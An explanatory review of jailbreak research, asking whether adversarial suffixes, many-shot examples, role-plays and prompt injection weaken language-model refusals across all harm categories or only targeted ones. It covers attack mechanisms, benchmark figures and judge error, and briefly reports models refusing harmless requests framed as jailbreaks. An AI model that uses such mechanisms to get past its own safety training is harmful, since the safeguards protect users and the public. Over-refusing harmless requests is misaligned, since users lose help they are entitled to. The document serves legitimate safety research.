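# Does a compromised context weaken a model's safety uniformly or only for targeted behaviors?

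## What would count as a general failure of safety, and what as a narrow one?

A large language model generates text by continuing the text it is given, which is called its context. In a chat product, the context usually starts with a system prompt, where the company running the product sets out the model's job and limits, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies. If the model can search the web, open files or run programs, the results are added to the context too. Developers train models to refuse some requests and to prioritize some parties' instructions over others', but people have found many ways to write text that gets around this training. A context is compromised when it contains text meant to make the model act against its safety training or its legitimate instructions. If a compromised context gets a model to give one forbidden answer, the model may have become less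 safe in general, or only the behavior the attacker targeted may have changed.

The design of these systems does not separate instructions from other text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the two as mixed together in one context, where the model resolves conflicts by learned rules of thumb. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, companies' documents rank the trainer's hard rules first, then the platform's system prompt, then the application developer's instructions. But the model has only learned this ranking, and other text in the context can disrupt it.

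Refusal also comes from training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's two-stage method. The developer first trains the model to reproduce good example answers to sample requests, then has it answer many more requests, scores the answers, and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Older training scored a reply to a sensitive request on whether the model had correctly refused or complied, which tied safety to how the request sounded. OpenAI's o3, for example, fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, the company changed the score to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way may respond to a harmful request with harmless generalities, which is neither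 a refusal nor a failure, so a safety test has to examine what the answer contains.

A jailbreak is input written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the jailbreaker is typically the user. In a prompt injection, the model reads instructions hidden in material such as a web page or a tool result and follows them as if they came from its user or operator. An injection that makes a translation tool write computer code, an example from *SoK*, breaks the application's rules but no safety rule. Some papers also use "injection" for a user's own message that overrides the operator. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that a model secure against jailbreaks can still follow such a message, because the task would be permissible in another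 setting.

Some of the evidence comes from a model's activations, the intermediate lists of numbers that its layers compute from each fragment of text to predict the next one. A linear direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying an activation list h by a direction d, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a single number, h·d, which measures how strongly h points along d. Strength along the refusal direction, for example, tracks whether the model refuses. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an earlier method, SafeSteer, that pushes activations toward a different direction for each category of harm. If every refusal depended on one shared direction, a context that suppressed activity along it would affect all categories together, but if refusals depended on separate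 directions, a context could affect one category and miss the others.

### Two hypotheses, and three senses of "uniform"

One hypothesis, uniform weakening, is that a compromised context lowers safe behavior across the board. Another, targeted redirection, is that it changes only the behavior the attacker aimed at. Uniform weakening predicts large off-target effects, which are changes in safe behavior on requests or behaviors the attacker did not target. Targeted redirection predicts almost none. A real attack may fall anywhere in between. "Across the board" can also mean at least three things.

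A safety failure can be general across harm categories, the classes of prohibited request such as fraud, hate speech or weapons. For example, an attack built for fraud is general in this sense if it also works on weapons requests. Unequal resistance between categories is a related but weaker finding. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that 67 percent of requests for terrorist content stayed blocked throughout as a model's operating conditions varied, compared with 12 percent of requests for malicious software. Every category was a target, so the figures show which refusals are sturdier but not whether an attack on one category weakens others.

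A failure can also be general in the sense that it affects several kinds of safe behavior: refusing, recognizing that a request is harmful, giving sound advice on ordinary questions, and obeying the right party when instructions conflict. A model could stop refusing but still do the other three. Tests of ordinary advice need to control for competence, because some jailbreaks make models worse at everything. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss on five benchmarks. Averaged over jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30 to 40 percent of its normal performance, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its longest reasoning setting, lost 0 to 25 percent. Bad medical advice from a jailbroken small model may therefore reflect lost competence rather than weakened safety.

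A failure can also be general across later turns of a conversation. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 by attacking them in the opening turn and then asking further harmful questions in plain words. When the opening turn contained an adversarial suffix (a string found by automated search that makes compliance more likely), the models answered an average of 21 percent of unrelated follow-ups and 55 percent of related ones. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 4 percent of the unrelated questions and 25 percent of the related ones. These gaps are limited evidence that the failure mostly stays on topic, because the researchers asked related questions only after the opening attack had succeeded but asked unrelated ones in every case. The attack also doesn't account for all of the 21 percent. Mistral 7B Instruct, which has weak safety training,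 answered 40 percent of the unrelated questions and might have answered many of them in a fresh conversation.

An attack can be broad in one sense and narrow in another. An adversarial suffix might work on every harm category but have no effect on a harmful question asked without it two turns later. A long role-play might weaken refusals for a whole conversation, but only on one subject.

### Measuring an off-target effect

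The test for whether a failure is general or narrow measures each behavior on the same requests with and without the attack, and separates the behavior the attacker targeted from the rest. In an invented example, a model refuses nearly all requests in three categories, and two attackers each build an attack aimed at fraud requests.

| Share of requests refused | Fraud (target) | Hate speech | Weapons |
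|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Broad attack | 20% | 25% | 22% |
| Narrow attack | 20% | 95% | 94% |

Both attacks cut refusal of fraud requests by 78 points, and a test confined to fraud could not tell them apart. Off target, the broad attack takes away 72 and 74 points, a mean of 73, while the narrow one takes away 2 and 2. Dividing the mean off-target drop by the on-target drop gives an off-target ratio:

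broad attack: 73 / 78 = 0.94

narrow attack: 2 / 78 = 0.03

A ratio near 1 fits uniform weakening, and a ratio near 0 fits targeted redirection. The same calculation works with later turns in place of the other two categories. For different kinds of behavior, it is safer to report the drops side by side, because a ten-point drop in refusals is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in sound advice. The ratio means little when the attack barely works on its own target. Small ratios also need large samples. With 50 requests per category, a score of 95 percent has a standard error of about three points, so a ratio of 0.03 cannot be distinguished from zero.

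Both halves of the ratio also need the same definition of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) examines an older study that compared two attacks, counting one as successful if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful and giving the other a single try. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Sampling the target category hundreds of times and the others once can therefore make an attack look narrow even if it weakens safety equally in all of them.

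### What can distort the comparison

Harm categories rarely start with the same rate of unsafe answers, so final rates and increases can suggest different conclusions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight freely downloadable models 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The overall share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. It rose from 1.56 to 16.67 percent for violent crimes and from 14.06 to 16.05 percent for suicide and self-harm. The failure looks uniform when judged by the final rates, which are within a point of each other, but selective when judged by the increases of 15 and 2 points. Dividing the smaller increase by the larger gives 0.13, which makes it look as if the jailbreaks hardly affected self-harm requests. I would treat neither comparison as decisive, and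 the starting rates are also based on very few unsafe answers. With 24 requests per category and eight models, 1.56 percent is three answers out of 192.

Part of that contrast is a ceiling effect, since a failure rate that is already high has less room to rise. The extreme case is a category whose requests were never harmful. In one set of test requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, models had "failed" on 80 to 94 percent of requests in some categories before any attack, and the adult-content requests included questions about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. No jailbreak could raise such high rates much, so those categories would look protected. A very strong attack also hides differences between categories, because it pushes all of them close to total failure.

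Most studies use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, a true attack success rate of α is measured as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent because the balance of false positives and missed harms differs between the models. The same can happen with two harm categories, so a judge that overflags hate speech and misses fraud can create a false off-target effect or hide a real one.

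A judge's error rate also varies with the answers it scores, so there is no fixed rate to correct for. The MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of harmless answers in its calibration set. At that rate, the benchmark would have measured at least 37.9 percent unsafe answers, but it measured 18.65 percent. The judge must therefore have erred far less often on most of the benchmark's answers, presumably because a flat refusal is easy to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance, with accuracy that varied by category. The sample was hard to judge because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged.

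The choice of attacks also affects how general a failure looks. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each MLCommons attack by their success on about fifteen trial requests, roughly one per category. An attack that works on only one topic would score badly in such a trial, so the selected attacks are poor evidence of how broad a typical attack is. Pooling the results of enough narrow attacks also makes them look like one broad attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 settings of one attack on the small model Mistral-7B. The average setting worked on 16 percent of requests and the best on 81 percent, but for every request, at least one setting worked.

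### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave two early explanations of jailbreaks that still frame much of the discussion: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These objectives compete when an attacker writes a request that the model can't refuse without going against the first two. GPT-4 complied with 25 percent of 32 harmful requests when it was told not to use the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when that instruction was reversed. Generalization is mismatched when the model can understand an input that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 complied with 34 percent of the requests when they were encoded, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them and so gave few harmful answers.

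Wei and colleagues did not say how far either failure should spread, but each explanation implies an answer. Competing objectives are not tied to a topic, so an instruction that makes refusal conflict with the model's other objectives should work on fraud as well as on weapons. It should keep working for as long as it stays in the context, but it should not impair the model's recognition of harm or its everyday advice. Under mismatched generalization, the failure should cover exactly what safety training missed. If the training missed a form of writing, harmful requests on any topic succeed when written that way, but the model should again refuse a plainly worded request in the next turn. If the training missed a topic, the failure stays within that topic. Both explanations therefore allow for jailbreaks that work on every category of harm, and the model's behavior in later turns is a better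 way to distinguish them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization again by combining techniques that a model resists individually.

In the 2023 results, the strongest combination of techniques worked across many kinds of harm. It succeeded with GPT-4 on 94 percent of the 32 requests and on 93 percent of a further 317, and an attack confined to one or two kinds of harm could not reach such figures on sets that varied. A technique that worked on a quarter of the requests might have been weak across many kinds of harm or strong on only a few. An attack can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and it also refused a harmless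 control request inside those role-plays. Something similar may explain why Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it in the MLCommons figures. These models may have refused whatever looked like a jailbreak, an explanation that Maple and colleagues leave open, or they may have been unable to follow the disguised requests.

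## Do universal jailbreaks work on every category of harmful request?

A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works unchanged on many different harmful requests. An attack could count as universal because it works on four in five requests, yet still fail on every request about terrorism. Most studies of universal jailbreaks count how many requests succeed, but only a few recent ones break that count down by harm category.

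### Adversarial suffixes on unseen requests

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to produce such an attack. They fitted a single adversarial suffix to 25 harmful requests, then attached it unchanged to 100 new ones. Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, complied with 100 percent of the original requests and 98 percent of the new ones. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 88 percent of the original requests and 84 percent of the new ones. The suffix was therefore almost as effective on requests it had not been fitted to.

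Suffixes fitted to small open models also worked on some commercial ones. On 388 unseen requests, a single suffix got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47 percent, GPT-4 with 29 percent and Claude 2 with 2 percent. When the researchers tried several suffixes on each request and counted it as a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 87 percent for GPT-3.5 and 47 percent for GPT-4. This is another case where pooled attacks look broader than any single attack is. All of these models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest. In 2026, Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates in the older jailbreak literature. They suggest that newer models may resist the old attacks better and that studies define success differently.

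The 2023 requests came from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues built for the purpose, and were unevenly spread over kinds of harm. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* later sorted a 520-request version by category. Malicious software accounted for 162 requests and other illegal activities for 122, but only 12 concerned terrorist content and 10 child endangerment. An attack that failed on all 94 requests about physical harm, terrorism and child endangerment but worked on everything else would succeed on 82 percent of the collection, close to the 84 percent for Llama 2. The real failures were probably less clustered than that, but the overall rate doesn't rule out such clustering.

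An early hint of such clustering came from Zou and colleagues, who noted that models could still resist requests involving extreme harm, even with the suffix attached. This resistance was easy to overcome, at least in GPT-3.5. One of the researchers reworded each failed request in at most 30 seconds and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

### The price of universality

A suffix made for many requests may work less well on each of them than a suffix made for that request alone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) tabulates the percentage of requests on which each kind of suffix worked in HarmBench, a benchmark that runs different attacks on the same harmful requests.

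| Model | No attack | One suffix for many requests | A separate suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 5.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 |

With the two Qwen models, the shared suffix was at least 90 percent as successful as the separate ones. With Llama 2, it was 58 percent as successful at the smallest size, 31 percent at the middle size and 15 percent at the largest. If a suffix worked by switching off refusal altogether, one that succeeded on a single request should succeed on the rest, and the last two columns should match. They nearly do for Qwen. Llama 2's refusals might be hard to remove all at once, but the gap might also arise because the search can miss a widely effective string even if one exists. The search did poorly on Llama 2 even with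 separate suffixes, which worked on only about a third of the requests.

In Zou and colleagues' own tests on Llama 2 7B, by contrast, the shared suffix worked better than suffixes fitted to single requests, which succeeded on 56 percent of 100 requests, compared with 84 percent for the shared suffix. A search may find better suffixes when it uses 25 requests instead of one. The shared suffix also did far better in these tests than in HarmBench, where it succeeded 20 percent of the time on the same model. The requests and judges differed, and HarmBench runs every model with its default system prompt, which for Llama 2 contains explicit safety guidelines. How much effectiveness a shared suffix loses, if any, therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

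### What makes a suffix universal

Jailbreak suffixes from the same search differ widely in how many harmful requests they work on. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes for the small model Gemma 2 2B, fitting each to one harmful request. They combined these with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 attacks. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest on between 20 and 60 percent. Successes on requests a suffix was not fitted to are off-target effects, although some of those requests shared a topic with the original.

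The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. In a smaller test, suffixes fitted to one request worked on an average of 35 percent of all requests with Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11 percent with Gemma 2 2B and 2 percent with Llama 3.1 8B.

To learn what sets the broad suffixes apart, Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how information moves through the model. A model processes text as fragments called tokens, and an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few fixed formatting tokens sit between the user's message and the reply and mark where the reply begins. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these formatting tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the words of the reply made only some of them fail. The researchers also took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful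 and one failed attack on the same request. They copied what attention had delivered to the formatting tokens in the successful attack into the failed one, and in most pairs the failed attack then worked.

They measured the suffix's influence with a dominance score. Let Y be the list of numbers that attention adds to the last token before the reply in one layer, and let Y_suffix be the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

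D = (Y_suffix · Y) / (Y · Y)

and the scores of all the parts of the input add up to 1. In an invented case where Y is (3, 4), with (3, 3) coming from the suffix and (0, 1) from the harmful request, the suffix scores 21/25, or 0.84, and the request 4/25, or 0.16.

Successful suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including human-written jailbreak instructions. The request's contribution shrank to almost nothing from the early layers onward. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in one later layer had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests that a suffix unlocked. The pattern also appeared when the researchers measured dominance on just one harmful request, and when they looked only at attacks that ended in refusal.

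These results give a reason to expect universal suffixes to work regardless of topic. Just before the model replies, the last token holds little information about the request, whether it concerns fraud or weapons. (Arditi and colleagues describe a related effect, in which suffixes suppress the refusal direction.) The model can still answer, presumably because the reply's tokens draw directly on the text of the request. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70 percent of the variation in the suffixes' ranking unexplained, so something besides dominance also affects how many requests a suffix unlocks, and topic may be part of it.

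Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped most of the attacks by weakening the strongest 1 percent of the connections from the user's text to the formatting tokens. They tested the change on about 1,500 attack prompts, roughly 60 percent of which had worked on each model. The success rate fell to 9.3 percent on Gemma 2, 16.3 percent on Qwen2.5 and 23.7 percent on Llama 3.1, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability dropped by about two points at most. The success rate on Llama 3.1 was still more than a third of what it had been, so either the change missed some of the connections that mattered or the suffixes also work in another way.

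### Eleven harm categories with and without attack

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026, gives results by category. To choose the requests, the researchers tried a large public set on twelve models and kept those that at least two answered unsafely. They ranked the remaining requests by how many models answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 in each category from the top 75. The eight models in the final test received every prompt as a single message. The published results cover eleven attacks, because the researchers dropped a twelfth that the automated judge could not handle.

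The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, pooled over models and attacks. The last column compares odds, a measure explained below.

| Harm category | No attack | Under attack | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | +15.11 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | +14.20 | 5.7 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | +9.57 | 3.2 |
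| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | +9.58 | 2.6 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | +11.59 | 2.6 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | +8.29 | 1.9 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | +8.60 | 1.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | +1.99 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | +4.08 | 1.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | +2.89 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 | 0.8 |

The rate of unsafe answers differs across categories by almost 19 points without an attack and by at most 8 points under attack. As in the earlier comparison of violent crimes with self-harm, categories with similar rates under attack can have changed by very different amounts, from a rise of 15 points to a fall of nearly 3. About nine in ten of the unsafe answers on violent crimes under attack are beyond what the rate for plain requests would produce, compared with about one in eight for suicide and self-harm.

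Part of the inequality could be a ceiling effect. If the attacks had weakened every category equally and only the room to rise had differed, the odds of an unsafe answer (unsafe answers divided by safe ones) would have risen by a similar factor in each category. On violent crimes, the models gave 3 unsafe answers and 189 safe ones without an attack. Under attack, the odds rose from 0.016 to 0.20, a factor of 12.6. For suicide and self-harm, they rose from 0.164 to 0.191, a factor of 1.2. Overall, the odds rose by a factor of 1.8. The same factor in every category would have raised the share of unsafe answers to only about 3 percent for violent crimes and to 32 percent for sexual content.

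The factor of 12.6 is very uncertain. One more unsafe answer to the plain requests would lower it to 9.4, and one fewer would raise it to 19. The broader pattern does not depend on that category, because the rates of unsafe answers for weapons and child sexual exploitation also started low and rose steeply.

Maple and colleagues explain the pattern by how much refusal an attack can remove. In categories with a low starting rate, models nearly always refuse a plainly stated request. If the jailbreak disguises the request so that models no longer recognize it, refusals can fall furthest in these categories.

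That explains the steep rises but not the fall in sexual content. Suppose an attack works 15 percent of the time on any topic and otherwise leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The rate of unsafe answers for violent crimes would then be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0156, or 16.3 percent, very near the measured rate. For sexual content it would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2031, or 32.3 percent, nearly twice the measured rate. If the judge's scores are right, the failed attacks must therefore also have prevented some unsafe answers that a plain request would have produced. Again, the model may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, or failed to follow the disguised request. Suppose instead that an attack works about 18 percent of the time and otherwise draws a refusal or a useless answer. Every category would then end near 18 percent, wherever it started, which is roughly what the benchmark found.

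On this reading, success under attack depends more on the attack and the model than on the topic. The results by type of attack support this. Role-plays and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time and attacks that impose a structured format 32.8 percent, while encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the wording ranged from 12.0 to 14.9 percent. That spread of 24 points is three times the spread between harm categories. The models differed even more. The three smaller ones became less safe by about 21 points on average, and since the average over all eight was 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged almost no change. The rises in the table may therefore come mostly from the three small models. Results for each model by category would settle this, but MLCommons has not released them.

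The benchmark also includes jailbreaks that aren't universal. Some use a model to write a new version for each request, so the table shows how effective known jailbreaks are in each category, not how broadly a single unchanged text works across categories.

### One attack under changing system prompts

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, from August 2026, found larger differences between categories with a single attack on a single model, Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers changed only the system prompt, using the default and five personality descriptions unrelated to safety, such as a conscientious or an anxious personality. On the 520 AdvBench requests, the attack worked 1.5 percent of the time with the default and between 7.5 and 54 percent with the personalities. Without the attack, harmful requests failed under every system prompt in the study's main tests.

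Requests from a wide range of categories became newly vulnerable, but some categories resisted the attack more than others. The researchers counted a request as blocked if the attack failed under all six system prompts. About 8 of the 12 requests for terrorist content (67 percent) stayed blocked, as did 6 of the 10 on child endangerment and roughly 19 of the 162 for malicious software. The first two samples are small, so their 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 39 to 86 percent for terrorist content and 31 to 83 percent for child endangerment. The interval for malicious software is about 8 to 18 percent, so its lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that refusals hold up better when a request involves a direct threat to human life.

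The MLCommons figures show much less of this. Child sexual exploitation has the lowest rate under attack, but violent crimes and weapons are only a few points below hate and privacy. The two studies used different attacks, requests and judges, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, while most of the MLCommons models are much newer. The judge's strictness may also matter. The Llama 2 study counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the full ten points for a complete and comprehensive violation. A model that gave vague answers about terrorism and complete ones about malicious software would look more resistant on terrorism, even if it refused neither kind of request.

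### Training, judges or filters?

Developers may train models harder on some kinds of harm than on others. The Llama 2 researchers suggest that safety training makes models more robust to some harms than to others, and in the MLCommons tests, models handled plain requests more safely in some categories than in others, before any attack. But those starting rates also depend on how Maple and colleagues chose their requests. They discarded every request that fewer than two of the twelve screening models had answered unsafely, which probably removed many of the requests that models refuse most firmly. If severe categories had more of these, the benchmark understates how safely models respond in those categories.

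The judge can also create differences between categories, because the MLCommons rules differ by category. In nine categories, an answer is unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful behavior as acceptable. For privacy and sexual content, only practical help counts. A role-play that leads a model to approve of a crime without giving useful instructions can therefore raise the unsafe rate for violent crimes but not for sexual content. This may partly explain why sexual content and privacy are among the three categories with the smallest changes. The standard for child sexual exploitation is stricter than for the other categories, with no exemption for fiction, which makes its low unsafe rate under attack more impressive.

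If a judge's TPR and FPR (the shares of harmful and of harmless answers that it flags) are the same in every category, its errors shrink every true difference between categories by the factor TPR − FPR. The MLCommons judge missed 16.4 percent of the harmful answers in its calibration set. If it had also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless answers under attack, the factor would be 0.736, and the measured spread of 8 points would correspond to a true spread of nearly 11. Only errors that differ between categories could move sexual content from the highest rate to the middle of the table. The researchers checked the judge against 859 human labels, but the labelled answers came from only 15 requests, too few to estimate its accuracy in each of eleven categories. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares different judges' verdicts on the same answers.

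Separate filters probably don't explain either set of results. Some companies run classifiers alongside a model to catch particular categories of harm, but both studies used open-weight models, apparently without such classifiers. Filters may affect results for hosted products, however. In 2023, Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests before they reached the model.

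In hosted systems, the gap between categories can be very large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker said that breaking the same model's protections took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributed this to companies' investment in protecting against a small set of misuse requests. As a result, a model can look very robust in its developer's safety documentation while users quickly get it to produce toxic text.

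The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also reports that protection varies greatly with the type of request and the provider. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took about 40 times as much expert effort for one as for the other, though the attacks, once found, performed similarly. In that comparison, "universal" means that a single attack gets a high rate of compliance with requests about biological misuse. Such an attack need not work on fraud or hate speech. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

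More recent tests have not always had the same result. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. A successful attack in any of these three domains could do great damage, and the result does not show how the same models would handle requests involving defamation or self-harm.

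The tests on hosted models also cannot separate the effects of training from those of filters, because outside testers attack the whole product. Running the same requests and attacks with and without the filters would show how much training and filters each contribute in each category. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to work on both setups, and they expect systems with added filters to resist better. However, only the developer of a closed product can switch its filters off.

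## Do harmful examples on one topic unlock requests on another?

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Unlike an adversarial suffix, each example has a topic, such as fraud or weapons. Researchers can therefore use examples on one topic, end with a request on another, and measure whether the model becomes less likely to refuse it.

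The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. For example, a model that is shown several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, will translate the next one. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes the attack as the same process, in which enough examples of compliance with harmful requests lead the model to answer a new one that it would normally refuse. Bad examples can also change a model's answers to harmless questions, which is a different effect from losing refusals.

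### More examples, fewer refusals

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), measured the attack mainly on Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, so their success rates are out of date. They used a model without safety training to write about 2,500 harmful questions in each of four categories, along with compliant answers for the examples. They identified refusals with a classifier that was about 98 percent accurate on hand-labelled replies. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies when the examples matched the category of the final request.

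| Number of examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

In the researchers' summary, the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The improvement followed a power law:

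−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples, P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, and E is an average over requests and sets of examples. The minus sign makes the value positive, and a lower value means a more effective attack. K is the level the value approaches as n grows, C is how far above that level it starts with one example, and a is how quickly it falls.

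Suppose that C is 6, a is 0.5 and K is 0.2. With one example, the value is 6.2, which means a typical probability of e^(−6.2), or 0.2 percent. With 16 examples the value is 1.7 (18 percent), with 64 it is 0.95 (39 percent) and with 256 it is 0.575 (56 percent). However many examples are added, the probability stays below e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. These invented figures suit a one-word reply. For longer replies, the measured values ran into the hundreds, because the formula gives the probability of one exact wording.

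Safety training raised C but did not reduce a, even when Anil and colleagues trained a model specifically on short versions of the attack. In the invented case, if C doubled to 12, the attacker would need 256 examples to achieve what 64 achieved before. The exponent a was similar in all four harm categories, and the same kind of curve described how models learn trivia and logic tasks from examples. The researchers take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning.

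### Examples about discrimination, requests about deception

Anil and colleagues tested whether harmful examples on other topics would unlock requests about deception. Examples drawn only from discrimination did not. Examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. Deception was off target in both cases, so the off-target ratio was near 0 with the narrow examples and near 1 with the varied ones. Both contexts had the same number of examples and should have been similar in length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

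The paper's appendix repeats the test with varied examples for each of the four categories. In most categories, leaving out examples on the target's own topic weakened the attack, although it still became more effective as the number of examples grew. The full match with the baseline on deception was therefore not typical. The appendix does not test narrow examples further, so the evidence that they fail comes from a single pair of topics.

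Other researchers on the project used their own code to test Claude 2.0 on 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. With 128 mixed examples, the attack worked 31 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the best earlier attack. Examples from the request's own category worked even better, especially in small numbers, although the researchers had to repeat some of them to fill the context. The categories with the lowest success rates also appeared least often among the mixed examples. Both findings suggest that topic still matters when the examples are varied.

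Discrimination may also be an unusually poor source of examples. The sample question that Anil and colleagues give for that category asks for an argument, while those for the other categories ask how to do something. Claude may have learned to write prejudiced essays, which would not help it answer a request for a plan. A test with examples about regulated goods alone would help check this explanation, because those examples are just as narrow but share the how-to form of the other categories.

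If the result holds for other pairs of topics, learning from examples can explain it. Suppose a model behaves as if it assigned probabilities to three descriptions of the assistant in its context: the assistant refuses all harmful requests, answers only those about discrimination, or answers all of them. In an invented case, the probabilities start at 98.9, 1 and 0.1 percent, and a compliant example is twice as likely under a description that allows it as under one that doesn't. Twenty examples about discrimination practically rule out the first description but fit the other two equally well, so the odds are still 10 to 1 that the assistant answers only requests about discrimination. The model would answer almost every such request but only about 9 percent of those about deception. If ten of the 20 examples are about other topics, the probability that the assistant answers everything is about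 99 percent.

On this account, a model generalizes more broadly from harmful examples when they are more varied. The same kind of attack could then affect only targeted behaviors or weaken safety almost uniformly, depending on what the attacker puts in the context. Anil and colleagues suggest that a large and varied enough set of examples might even work as a universal jailbreak.

### Is it the examples or the length?

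In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that the length of the context matters more than its content. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 requests, after discarding any that models answered when asked plainly. To separate length from the number of examples, they filled a context of about 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful replies 92 percent of the time with the long examples, 87 percent with the medium ones and 64 percent with the short ones. When they used only 128 medium or short examples, which took up much less of the context, the rate was 4 percent for medium and 2 percent for short.

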